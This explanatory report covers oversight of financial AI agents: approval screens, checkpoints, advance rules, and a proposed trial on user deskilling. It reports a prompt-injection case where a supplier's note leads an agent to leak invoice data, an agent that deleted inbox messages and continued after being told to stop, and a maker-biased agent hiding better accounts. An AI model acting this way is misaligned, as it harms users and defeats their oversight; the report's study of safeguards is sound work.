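Muse uses its own web browser on a computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill out forms, book travel, buy things and negotiate a lower bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do.

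A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. They can also let Muse read from a service without changing anything, much like the read-only access some banks give agents. Ana could let Muse search her email for an insurance renewal this week without letting it reply to the insurer.

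Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and asks about more sensitive ones. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card.

Muse can pay at checkout with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Stripe says that users approve the total in the chat. If a shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase. Muse never sees the user's real card details, so a faulty agent would have trouble spending the money on something else.

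These measures protect the payment, but they don't help Ana judge whether to buy the item. GeekRadar points out that the price can be right even if the shoes are the wrong size. Ana has to check the item, the seller and the delivery date herself before she approves.

### What Ana needs to know

Suppose the agent asks Ana to approve moving the couple's $20,000 to a savings account at another bank. She needs five facts to judge the request.

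| Fact | What Ana should be able to see | What she could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Which bank will hold the money, and in whose name | The account belongs to a fraudster |
| Amount | The sum, including any fees | The transfer empties the account that pays the mortgage |
| Purpose | What the transfer is meant to achieve | She wanted the money within reach, not the highest rate |
| Alternatives | What this account and others would pay over a full year | The 4.5% rate lasts only three months |
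| Reversibility | How soon she can get the money back, and at what cost | The account locks the money up for a year |

Software can show the customer the payee and the amount, and stop either from changing after the customer approves. European Union payment rules already require this for many online payments. The bank must show the customer both details, and the code that authorises the payment works only for that payee and amount, so changing the amount from €50 to €500 makes the code invalid.

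Neither this rule nor a single-use card helps if a fraudster has persuaded Ana to pay him, because she will approve the payment he wants. Banks' scam warnings are meant to make customers reconsider at that point. But a warning that looks the same before every transfer will probably lose people's attention, as the unchanging app notices did in the three-week experiment with students. Banks might hold customers' attention longer if they showed warnings only before unusual payments and told customers what was unusual.

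Purpose and alternatives are harder to show on a screen, because the agent has to know what Ana wants the money for and somebody has to have looked at other accounts. The agent's maker may also have little reason to show them. Axios reports that Muse carries no advertising but that Meta is exploring ways to earn revenue from commerce. An agent whose maker earned a commission on one account could show the correct payee and amount but leave out a better account.

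Ana needs to know less when a decision is easy to reverse. Link's protections for Muse purchases include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible items, so the wrong shoes would only be a nuisance. She should be more careful with a pension transfer she can't undo.

Preventing a bad transaction is also different from preserving Ana's competence. If her bank refuses any transfer above $1,000, she can't lose $20,000 in one mistaken transfer, but she learns nothing about savings accounts from the limit. An explanation of introductory rates could improve her judgment even if she still approves tonight's transfer.

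### Showing what the actions add up to

Approving a request that looks harmless can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

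The same thing could happen with savings. Ana tells her agent to keep at least $5,000 of her $20,000 where she can withdraw it immediately. Each month, the agent asks to move $4,000 into an account that locks the money up for a year. After three transfers, she can still withdraw $8,000. The fourth would leave $4,000, which breaks her rule, but the request looks just like the three she approved.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

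| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

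In the auditor example, the last screen quoted the user's instruction and showed that the attachment came from the full invoice data. The user had to decide whether sending it was allowed. For Ana's fourth transfer, a similar screen could quote her $5,000 rule and show that the transfer would leave $4,000 available for immediate withdrawal.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of forbidden requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen stated the consequence. The second drop may be due to chance, because after statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

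Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half of the requests they saw were forbidden. They might miss more in ordinary use, when forbidden requests are rare and people get used to approving. On the other hand, they weren't protecting their own money, and might be more careful if they were.

The more informative screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description. If the agent makes 40 payments a month, Ana would spend about 11 minutes reading the short descriptions or about 22 reading the consequence screens. She may be willing to read a consequence screen for a $2,000 payment but not for the water bill.

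The software that worked out the consequences could also block actions by itself, without anyone having to read anything. Hossain and colleagues ran two AI agents on tasks that contained malicious instructions, 120 runs each. Without blocking, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 runs. With blocking, they did so in six and seven, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The reduction in forbidden actions was larger than any of the screens achieved, though in a different test.

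The blocking software needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When some of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, instead of 86%. A household's accounts are often spread over several banks, so such gaps seem likely. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking people about cases where the software is unsure. They also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice the mistake.

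The higher comprehension scores are encouraging, but they measure only how well people understood the request in front of them. Ana could understand the fourth transfer because the screen had done the subtraction for her, and still not know how much money she has available without being told.

### When to ask

An agent that opens a new savings account has to compare offers, choose one, fill in the application and move the money. If it asks for Ana's approval only at the last step, the application will already be finished and she may not want to start again. Using the agent will save her little time if it asks at every step.

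Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to find the best point between these extremes. They first had eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When the result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

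Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checkpoints. In simplified form, the expected time for each stretch of work is:

time to check + chance of an error × time to find it, correct it and redo the work

Letting the agent work longer between checks reduces the number of checks, but it makes an error before each check more likely and gives the agent more to redo. In the study's shopping task, the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it had only a 34% chance of completing all eight steps without an error (0.875⁸ = 0.34). Redoing a step took 20 seconds, so if the first step was wrong and the user checked only at the end, redoing all eight took 160 seconds. A check after four steps would have cut that to 80 seconds.

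The researchers then tested the model's checkpoints on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. With the checkpoints, tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late.

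This is a good reason to ask Ana which account to choose before the agent fills in any forms. It also fits the behaviour of Claude Code's users, who reject plans far more often than single actions. But the experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that people with checkpoints miss fewer errors.

The model also accounts only for time, so it gives a step that could lose Ana $2,000 no more weight than a harmless one that takes equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Asking users where they want checks might not be enough, because participants expected to need fewer checks on tasks they thought were simple, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them.

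Another assumption is that the user can tell a right result from a wrong one. In the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Two of those five were hotel bookings, where the agent might, for example, choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Many financial choices are similarly hard to judge as right or wrong. Whether a one-year savings account suits Ana and Ben depends on what they expect to spend this year.

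A schedule designed to save time would also give Ana less practice as her agent improved, recreating the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. If each step were right 99% of the time, the agent would complete eight steps without an error in 92% of cases, so there would be less reason to interrupt her.

### Rules set in advance

Ana could avoid many requests by telling the agent beforehand what it may and may not do. In the August 2026 experiment with a simulated assistant, Yan compared three groups: people who set such rules, people who approved every action, and people for whom an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them.

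Overall, the people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved each action individually (95% interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14 points fewer than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan got a similar result using only the randomly assigned participants, though just 16 of them had set rules.

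Participants wrote 140 rules, and most left the decision to the user each time, with 114 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically. The "never" rules stopped 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention.

People often went against their earlier preferences when asked to approve an action. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle various example actions. Participants had answered "never" for 56 of the unrequested actions that later came up for approval, but they approved 24 of them anyway. A firm rule would have held them to their earlier answers, although some may have had good reasons to change their minds.

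Firm rules can also block actions the user needs. Yan's four categories were broad, so a ban on spending money would stop the assistant from booking a ride the user had asked for. In total, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But broad categories don't fully explain why people avoided firm rules, since 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for reading private information, where a ban would have blocked no necessary actions.

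A narrower rule might be easier to commit to. Ana could forbid transfers of more than $500 to anyone she hasn't paid before, which would not affect her regular bills. Yan suggests that an agent could propose such rules after seeing what a user repeatedly approves. For actions that are easy to undo, the agent could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. They did not clearly save time over a single day, because people also had to set them up, but they should save more time if people keep them for months.

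Any rule has to be enforceable without the agent's cooperation. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Partly for this reason, Muse's Sentinel is a separate system, so the agent doesn't decide whether its own actions are allowed.

Even a separate system has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built software that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulated bans on each category, the software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A bank's limit on transfer size is more dependable because the bank only has to compare two numbers.

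Setting a good rule takes some financial judgment. To choose the $5,000 minimum, Ana has to think about what the household spends and what might go wrong. After that, the rule works even if she forgets why she chose that number. She would probably keep more of that judgment if the agent asked her to choose the figure again each year without first showing her the old one.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's choice

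Some designs deliberately make approval harder. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people's habit of accepting an AI's answer, for example by making them give their own answer first. The researchers concluded that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI.

In two of the experiments on financial advice, the one with German bank customers and the one with selective AI advice, everyone chose before seeing any advice, so these experiments can't show whether choosing first made people better at judging the advice.

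The Zurich walkers who chose their own landmarks learned their route better, which indirectly supports having Ana compare accounts before she sees the agent's recommendation. The walkers had to look at the street and decide what mattered, and Ana would do roughly the same with the accounts.

For the savings transfer, the agent could list three accounts with their full terms, hide its own preference and ask Ana to pick one. If she picks the account that pays 4.5%, the agent then shows her that this rate is temporary and that her current account would pay more over the year. She learns about introductory rates from a decision about her own money, before the money moves.

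If Ana and the agent choose the same account, her approval also means more than a click on "accept", because she chose it on her own. If they disagree, she has a reason to look more closely. She might still defer to a fluent explanation, as many people did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund.

The design has at least two weaknesses. Ana can tap the first account on the list just to reach the recommendation, then approve it without comparing the accounts. The agent also decides which three accounts she sees, so an agent that favoured its maker's partners could leave out the best offer. She would need a comparison from another source to notice.

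It would also be too burdensome for routine payments. Of the 480 payments and transfers an agent might make in a year, perhaps four involve a real choice, such as where to keep the savings or whether to renew the car insurance. If Ana spent 15 minutes on each, it would take her an hour a year. Spending limits and automatic checks could handle most of the other 476. Users of the French robo-adviser lost only a few euros a year on average by having the final say, which is some evidence that leaving a few decisions to the customer need not cost much.

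An hour a year is little time to spend guarding against a serious failure, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to keep Ben in practice. It would almost certainly be too little for Clara, whose first choices would be guesses. She would need to practise on more decisions, and the agent would have to explain why an account was a poor choice as well as which one was better.

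## Measuring what users still understand over time

A trial could test whether making a few real choices a year keeps Ben in practice, but it would have to measure what he can do without the agent. The figures companies usually have, such as customer satisfaction and investment returns, can improve while his competence declines.

Satisfaction is a poor guide because people can be content with bad advice, as they were when a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds. Returns reflect the household's decisions, no matter who made them. If the agent finds a better savings account, Ana earns more whether or not she understands why. Mistakes can also take a long time to show up in returns. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that even financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment decision turned out.

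Schools have a similar problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that adopting AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have thought the students were learning more. Students chose when to adopt AI, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how they would have scored without it.

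Asking people how skilled they feel doesn't solve the problem, because confidence can rise without knowledge. The National Endowment for Financial Education's *Online Financial Information for College Students* (2020) describes a randomised trial with 256 final-year students. Half took two and a half hours of online lessons on topics such as budgeting and credit. They did no better than the others on general financial questions, yet they felt more confident about managing money a week, three months and six months later, though this difference had gone after a year. The lessons may have taught something the general questions missed, since students improved on the lessons' own quizzes, but the comparison group never took those quizzes.

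People's reports of their own dependence on AI are also hard to interpret. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25 for *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent on chatbots, but their scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence. Some participants said their abilities were wasting away, but the researchers did not test those abilities.

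### What quizzes and skill ratings miss

The three-question quiz is too short to track small changes in one person's knowledge. *The P-Fin 8 Index* (2026), from the Global Financial Literacy Excellence Center (GFLEC), offers a slightly longer alternative, with one question from each of the eight areas in the 28-question test, including borrowing, insurance and investing. In the borrowing question, José owes $1,000 at 20% a year, compounded annually, and pays nothing. Respondents choose how long the debt takes to double, and the answer is less than five years (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

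Each correct answer earns a point, and "don't know" earns nothing. Ben could get all eight points and still be unable to find the transfer screen or say when the mortgage payment leaves his account. A quiz also points him to a problem, whereas he would have to notice a misleading savings offer himself. Guessing can also inflate his score, because most questions have three answers besides "don't know" and a lucky guess adds one of the eight points.

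The scale in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Measuring financial skill* (2018) covers more of what people do with their knowledge. The report defines financial skill as the ability to find, process and act on financial information. But all ten items are self-ratings, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment," so the scale doesn't test whether people can recognise one.

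Scores run from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 among American adults. In the CFPB's survey, scores correlated at 0.70 with how well people said they followed through on their financial goals, but only at 0.23 with a test of financial knowledge and 0.07 with two questions on probability. The scale therefore seems to measure aspects of self-control and confidence that quizzes don't, but it can't replace a test of judgment.

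An agent could even raise Ana's score while her own skill declined. She could truthfully agree with the item "I know where to find the advice I need to make decisions involving money" because the agent is on her phone. Another item is about whether she knows how to make herself save, which the agent now does for her.

Small changes in one person's score are also unreliable. If Ana starts at 50 and answers two items one step more positively, her score rises to 54. The CFPB warns that such a change may not reflect any real difference in skill. Its published figures imply a typical error of about 3.5 points in a single score, so a change of less than about ten points could easily be noise. Averages for large groups are much more precise, but they still rely on self-ratings.

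NEFE's *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Financial Literacy* proposes combining a knowledge quiz with the CFPB scale and a measure of people's belief in their own abilities. Together these capture more than any one of them alone, but a combined score would be misleading in a study of delegation. If Ana's knowledge fell while her confidence rose, the two changes could cancel out in the score, even though together they would make her easier to mislead. Researchers should report the parts separately.

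### How quickly financial lessons fade

A trial has to last long enough for knowledge to fade. *The Stability and Predictive Power of Financial Literacy* (FINRA Foundation, 2020) notes that few datasets follow the same people's financial knowledge over time, so the best available evidence comes from courses.

In *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2013) combined 201 studies and found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's later financial behaviour, such as how much they saved. They also estimated that one hour of teaching had as much effect immediately afterwards as 12 hours had ten months later. After 18.5 months, even 24 hours of teaching had no statistically significant effect.

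They concluded that education should come "just in time", shortly before people need it. For Ana, that would mean a lesson on introductory rates when she is choosing a savings account, not a course two years earlier.

In *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised experiments with over 160,000 people. On average, education raised financial knowledge by 0.20 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by 0.10. They also argue that "0.1% of the differences" makes an effect sound smaller than it is, since by their conversion it corresponds to about 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size is small but could be worth having if the course is cheap.

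The table shows their estimates of the effect on behaviour at different times after a course. The later rows overlap, because a study that measured people after two years also counts as one that measured them after 18 months.

| Time since the course | Effect on behaviour, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 0.099 |
| 6 months or more | 0.071 |
| 12 months or more | 0.088 |
| 18 months or more | 0.065 |
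| 24 months or more | 0.057 |

The effect after two years is a little over half the effect in the first six months, but only seven experiments lasted that long, and the difference could be due to chance. The rows also compare different courses, so they don't show the same people forgetting.

Kaiser and colleagues attribute the earlier finding of rapid decay to too little data. Fernandes and colleagues had fitted a fairly complicated model to only 29 observations. When Kaiser and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to 419 estimates from 52 studies, they found no clear pattern. They conclude that the evidence is still too sparse to show whether the lessons last or fade.

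There is even less evidence on knowledge itself. The average gain in knowledge was 0.23 standard deviations in the first six months after a course and 0.14 after that, but only five experiments tested people between 12 and 18 months after a course, and none tested them later. *Is financial knowledge enough* (Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser, 2025), a review for Austria's central bank, found that the long-term effects of financial education for children also remain unclear.

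Courses may also be a poor guide to how fast Ben would forget. He spent fifteen years running real accounts, which probably left a more durable memory than ten hours in a classroom. He could keep most of his competence for two years and still lose it over ten, as the accountants who relied on an automated system did.

### A proposed two-year trial

Nobody appears to have run the trial proposed here. Researchers would recruit people who have never used a financial agent and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would manage their money without an agent. The second would get an agent that acts on standing instructions, like Ana and Ben's. The third would get an agent that explains important decisions and asks the user to choose before it reveals its own preference. Everyone would take the same tests at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months.

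| Test | What participants would do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Run a fictional household's accounts for a simulated month without an agent | Whether they can do the work themselves |
| Seeded errors | Accept or reject a set of proposals, some with planted errors | Whether they recognise a bad proposal |
| Own finances | Explain from memory what they own, owe and pay, and what would happen if their salary came late | Whether they understand their own situation |
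| Forecast | Predict their score before each test | Whether they know how much they have forgotten |
| Relearning | Take a half-hour lesson, then repeat a version of the withdrawal test | Whether a lost skill returns quickly |

The explanation test is the least like a quiz. Ana might know that inflation erodes savings but think that she and Ben have $20,000 available when the agent has locked up half of it. Graders who don't know which group she is in could check her explanation against the bank's records.

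The forecast matters because people who know their skills have declined can ask for help. If Ana predicts 15 correct answers out of 20 and gets nine, she has overestimated her score by six. If her forecast falls along with her score, delegation has weakened her skills, but she is aware of the decline.

The relearning test can distinguish Ben from Clara. Suppose each completes 40% of the withdrawal test. After a half-hour lesson, Ben might complete 85%, because the lesson reminds him of things he once knew, while Clara reaches only 50%. Ben's lapse would be a minor inconvenience if he had a free evening to recover, but Clara would need to learn the work from the beginning. Researchers should also repeat the test a week later, since people can follow instructions they have just read without retaining them.

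Comparing the first two groups would show how an agent affects competence, and comparing the second and third would show whether a more demanding design helps. Any benefit may be modest. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) suggests that discouraging people from asking AI for ready-made answers may help preserve learning, but that getting them to do better than people who never had AI is harder. Unlike the second group's agent, the third group's both explains and asks, so if it worked, researchers would need a fourth group to find out which feature was responsible.

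### How many people it would need

The trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. A financial course raises knowledge by about that much on average, so an agent that lowered knowledge by the same amount would roughly cancel the gain from a course. With a difference of this size, the average person in the better group would outscore about 58% of the other group.

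By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. These choices supply the 1.96 and 0.842 in the standard formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

If 30% of participants drop out, the trial has to start with about 562 people per group (393 ÷ 0.7), or 1,686 in all. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

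This is probably too few people to answer every question the trial should address. Experienced people like Ben and beginners like Clara need separate analyses, which would double the total to 3,372. Comparing all three pairs of groups also raises the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this would increase the number needed per group from 562 to about 749. Adjusting for people's initial scores would remove some of the noise, though. If those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, the trial would need only about half as many people.

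The trial would also need more people if some of the first group used agents. Some of the software developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway during a single session, so two years without agents is a lot to expect. If 30% of the first group started using an ordinary agent early, a true difference of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.14, and the trial would need roughly 800 people per group even before dropout. Researchers could encourage the first group to wait by offering them a free agent at the end of the trial.

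### Discernment and readiness to object

The seeded-error test measures H, the percentage of bad proposals that people reject, and F, the percentage of sound proposals that they reject. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect H but is no use as a supervisor, so H and F need to be read together.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns them into a measure of discernment and a measure of willingness to object. The first, called sensitivity or d′, is how well people tell bad proposals from sound ones. The second, called the response threshold or c, is how suspicious a proposal has to look before they reject it:

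d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 5% into −1.64 and 2% into −2.05. A d′ of zero means people reject bad and sound proposals equally often. A higher c means they object less readily.

Here is an invented group before and after two years with an agent.

| Measure | Start | After two years |
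|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals rejected (H) | 80% | 50% |
| Sound proposals rejected (F) | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Response threshold (c) | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Correct decisions if one proposal in 20 is bad | 94% | 96% |

People in this group have become worse at telling good proposals from bad ones and also less willing to object. Their higher threshold for objecting explains most of the drop in how many bad proposals they reject. They would reject 59% of bad proposals if only the threshold had changed, and 73% if only their discernment had changed. Teaching them about savings accounts might therefore help less than giving them a reason to object.

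Their overall accuracy nevertheless improves, because most proposals are sound and they now wrongly reject fewer of them. A company that reported only the share of correct decisions would call this progress. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a related pattern in an experiment. People were about equally accurate with different kinds of AI help, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to reach a conclusion.

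A higher threshold can be reasonable. If the agent has been right for two years, Ana has good reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Whether her threshold is too high depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do compared with the nuisance of rejecting a good one.

Sensitivity can also fall when people have forgotten nothing. Suppose the group kept all its original judgment but approved three-eighths of proposals without reading them. It would reject 50% of bad proposals and about 3% of sound ones, and d′ would fall to 1.86, even lower than in the table. To separate inattention from lost judgment, researchers should repeat the test with new proposals and require people to give a reason for each decision. If d′ recovers, the earlier drop came from inattention.

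To detect automation bias, people also have to see the evidence before the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measured how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice only in cases where their own first decision differed from the AI's. The trial would similarly ask Ana to choose an account first, then check whether the agent's advice led her to abandon a good choice.

The formulas fail for anyone with a perfect score, because z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction. The correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each count of proposals. Someone who rejects all ten bad proposals and none of the ten sound ones then gets an H of 95% and an F of 5%, for a d′ of 3.38. With so few proposals,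 individual scores would be rough, so the trial should mainly compare groups.

### Practice, dropout and planted errors

Repeated tests give people practice. GFLEC tells researchers not to change the wording or order of its eight questions, so by the fourth round some participants would remember the answers. The other tests could use new figures and products each time. All three groups would get the same practice, which keeps the comparison between them fair, but practice could shrink the difference researchers want to find. A withdrawal test every few months might itself keep Ben competent, for example. Researchers could check for this effect by testing a random part of each group only at the start and after 24 months.

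Recruiting extra people keeps the sample large enough when some leave the study, but it doesn't correct the bias that results if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the 70% of agent users who stay average 65 points on the final test, and the 30% who leave would have averaged 45 because they had come to depend on the agent. The group's true average is 59, but researchers would see 65. If the group without an agent averaged 62, researchers would conclude that agents raise scores by 3 points when they actually lower them by 3. Paying people well to take the final test would reduce this problem. Researchers should also keep testing people who stop using their agent and count them in their original group.

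The planted errors raise both ethical and practical questions. Nobody loses money by approving a mistake in a fictional account, but people may be more careful there than at home because they know it is a test. To find out whether Ben opens his monthly summary, researchers would have to plant an error in the real one, such as a second insurance payment that never took place. He might then spend an hour on the phone to the insurer, or cancel a genuine payment and lose his cover.

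Participants should therefore agree at the start that some summaries will contain harmless errors, without knowing when. Software should prevent planted proposals from moving money, and a helpline should be able to identify them immediately. Researchers should leave out people for whom a false alarm could be harmful, such as those behind on rent. These precautions would make participants somewhat more alert than ordinary users, so the trial would probably underestimate complacency. Participants might also keep distrusting an agent that had done nothing wrong, so researchers should show them every planted error when the trial ends.

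### A framework tested on simulated people

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a more general way to track what AI does to its users. They recommend switching the AI off at intervals and measuring how people perform alone, which is essentially a repeated withdrawal test. They call the change in that performance per unit of time the "human cognitive drift rate", and a negative rate means people are losing ability.

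Their other measures concern the person and the AI together. The "cognitive amplification index" compares their joint performance with that of whichever is better alone:

index = (joint performance − best performance alone) ÷ best performance alone

If Ana gets 60% of money decisions right alone, her agent gets 90% right and they get 90% right together, the index is zero. The "dependency ratio" is the AI's performance divided by the joint performance, which is 1 here, and the remaining measure is 1 minus that ratio, or 0. These values mean that Ana adds nothing to the agent's decisions. She and Ben may not mind, since their money is managed better than before. But they need to know whether she could cope if the agent failed, and only the drift rate is relevant to that.

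Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on 1,000 simulated people who used AI always, half the time or never. Those who always used it ended up with very little skill. The simulation can't show that this would happen to real people, because Di Santi and Florida assumed that people learn about 48 times faster without AI than with it and that their skills fade when they rely on it. They say they are testing the measures, not estimating how much ability people lose.

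In 2,640 combinations of settings, the person and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when skills did not fade. In this version of the model, people who used AI got the AI's result, so their own skill could not improve it. When the researchers let human skill add to the AI's work, the index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs. Preserving Ana's judgment therefore won't improve the couple's decisions unless the agent gives her a chance to use it.

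The simulation also shows a weakness in the drift rate. By the end, the rate was close to zero both for people who always used AI and for those who never did, presumably because the constant users had already lost most of what they had to lose. A researcher who began testing then would see stable performance and might conclude that AI was harmless. The proposed trial therefore tests people before they get an agent.

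Even testing Clara before she gets an agent isn't enough, because she has little skill to lose. If she scores 20 out of 100 then and 20 again two years later, her ability would count as preserved under the framework, even if similar beginners without an agent had risen to 50.
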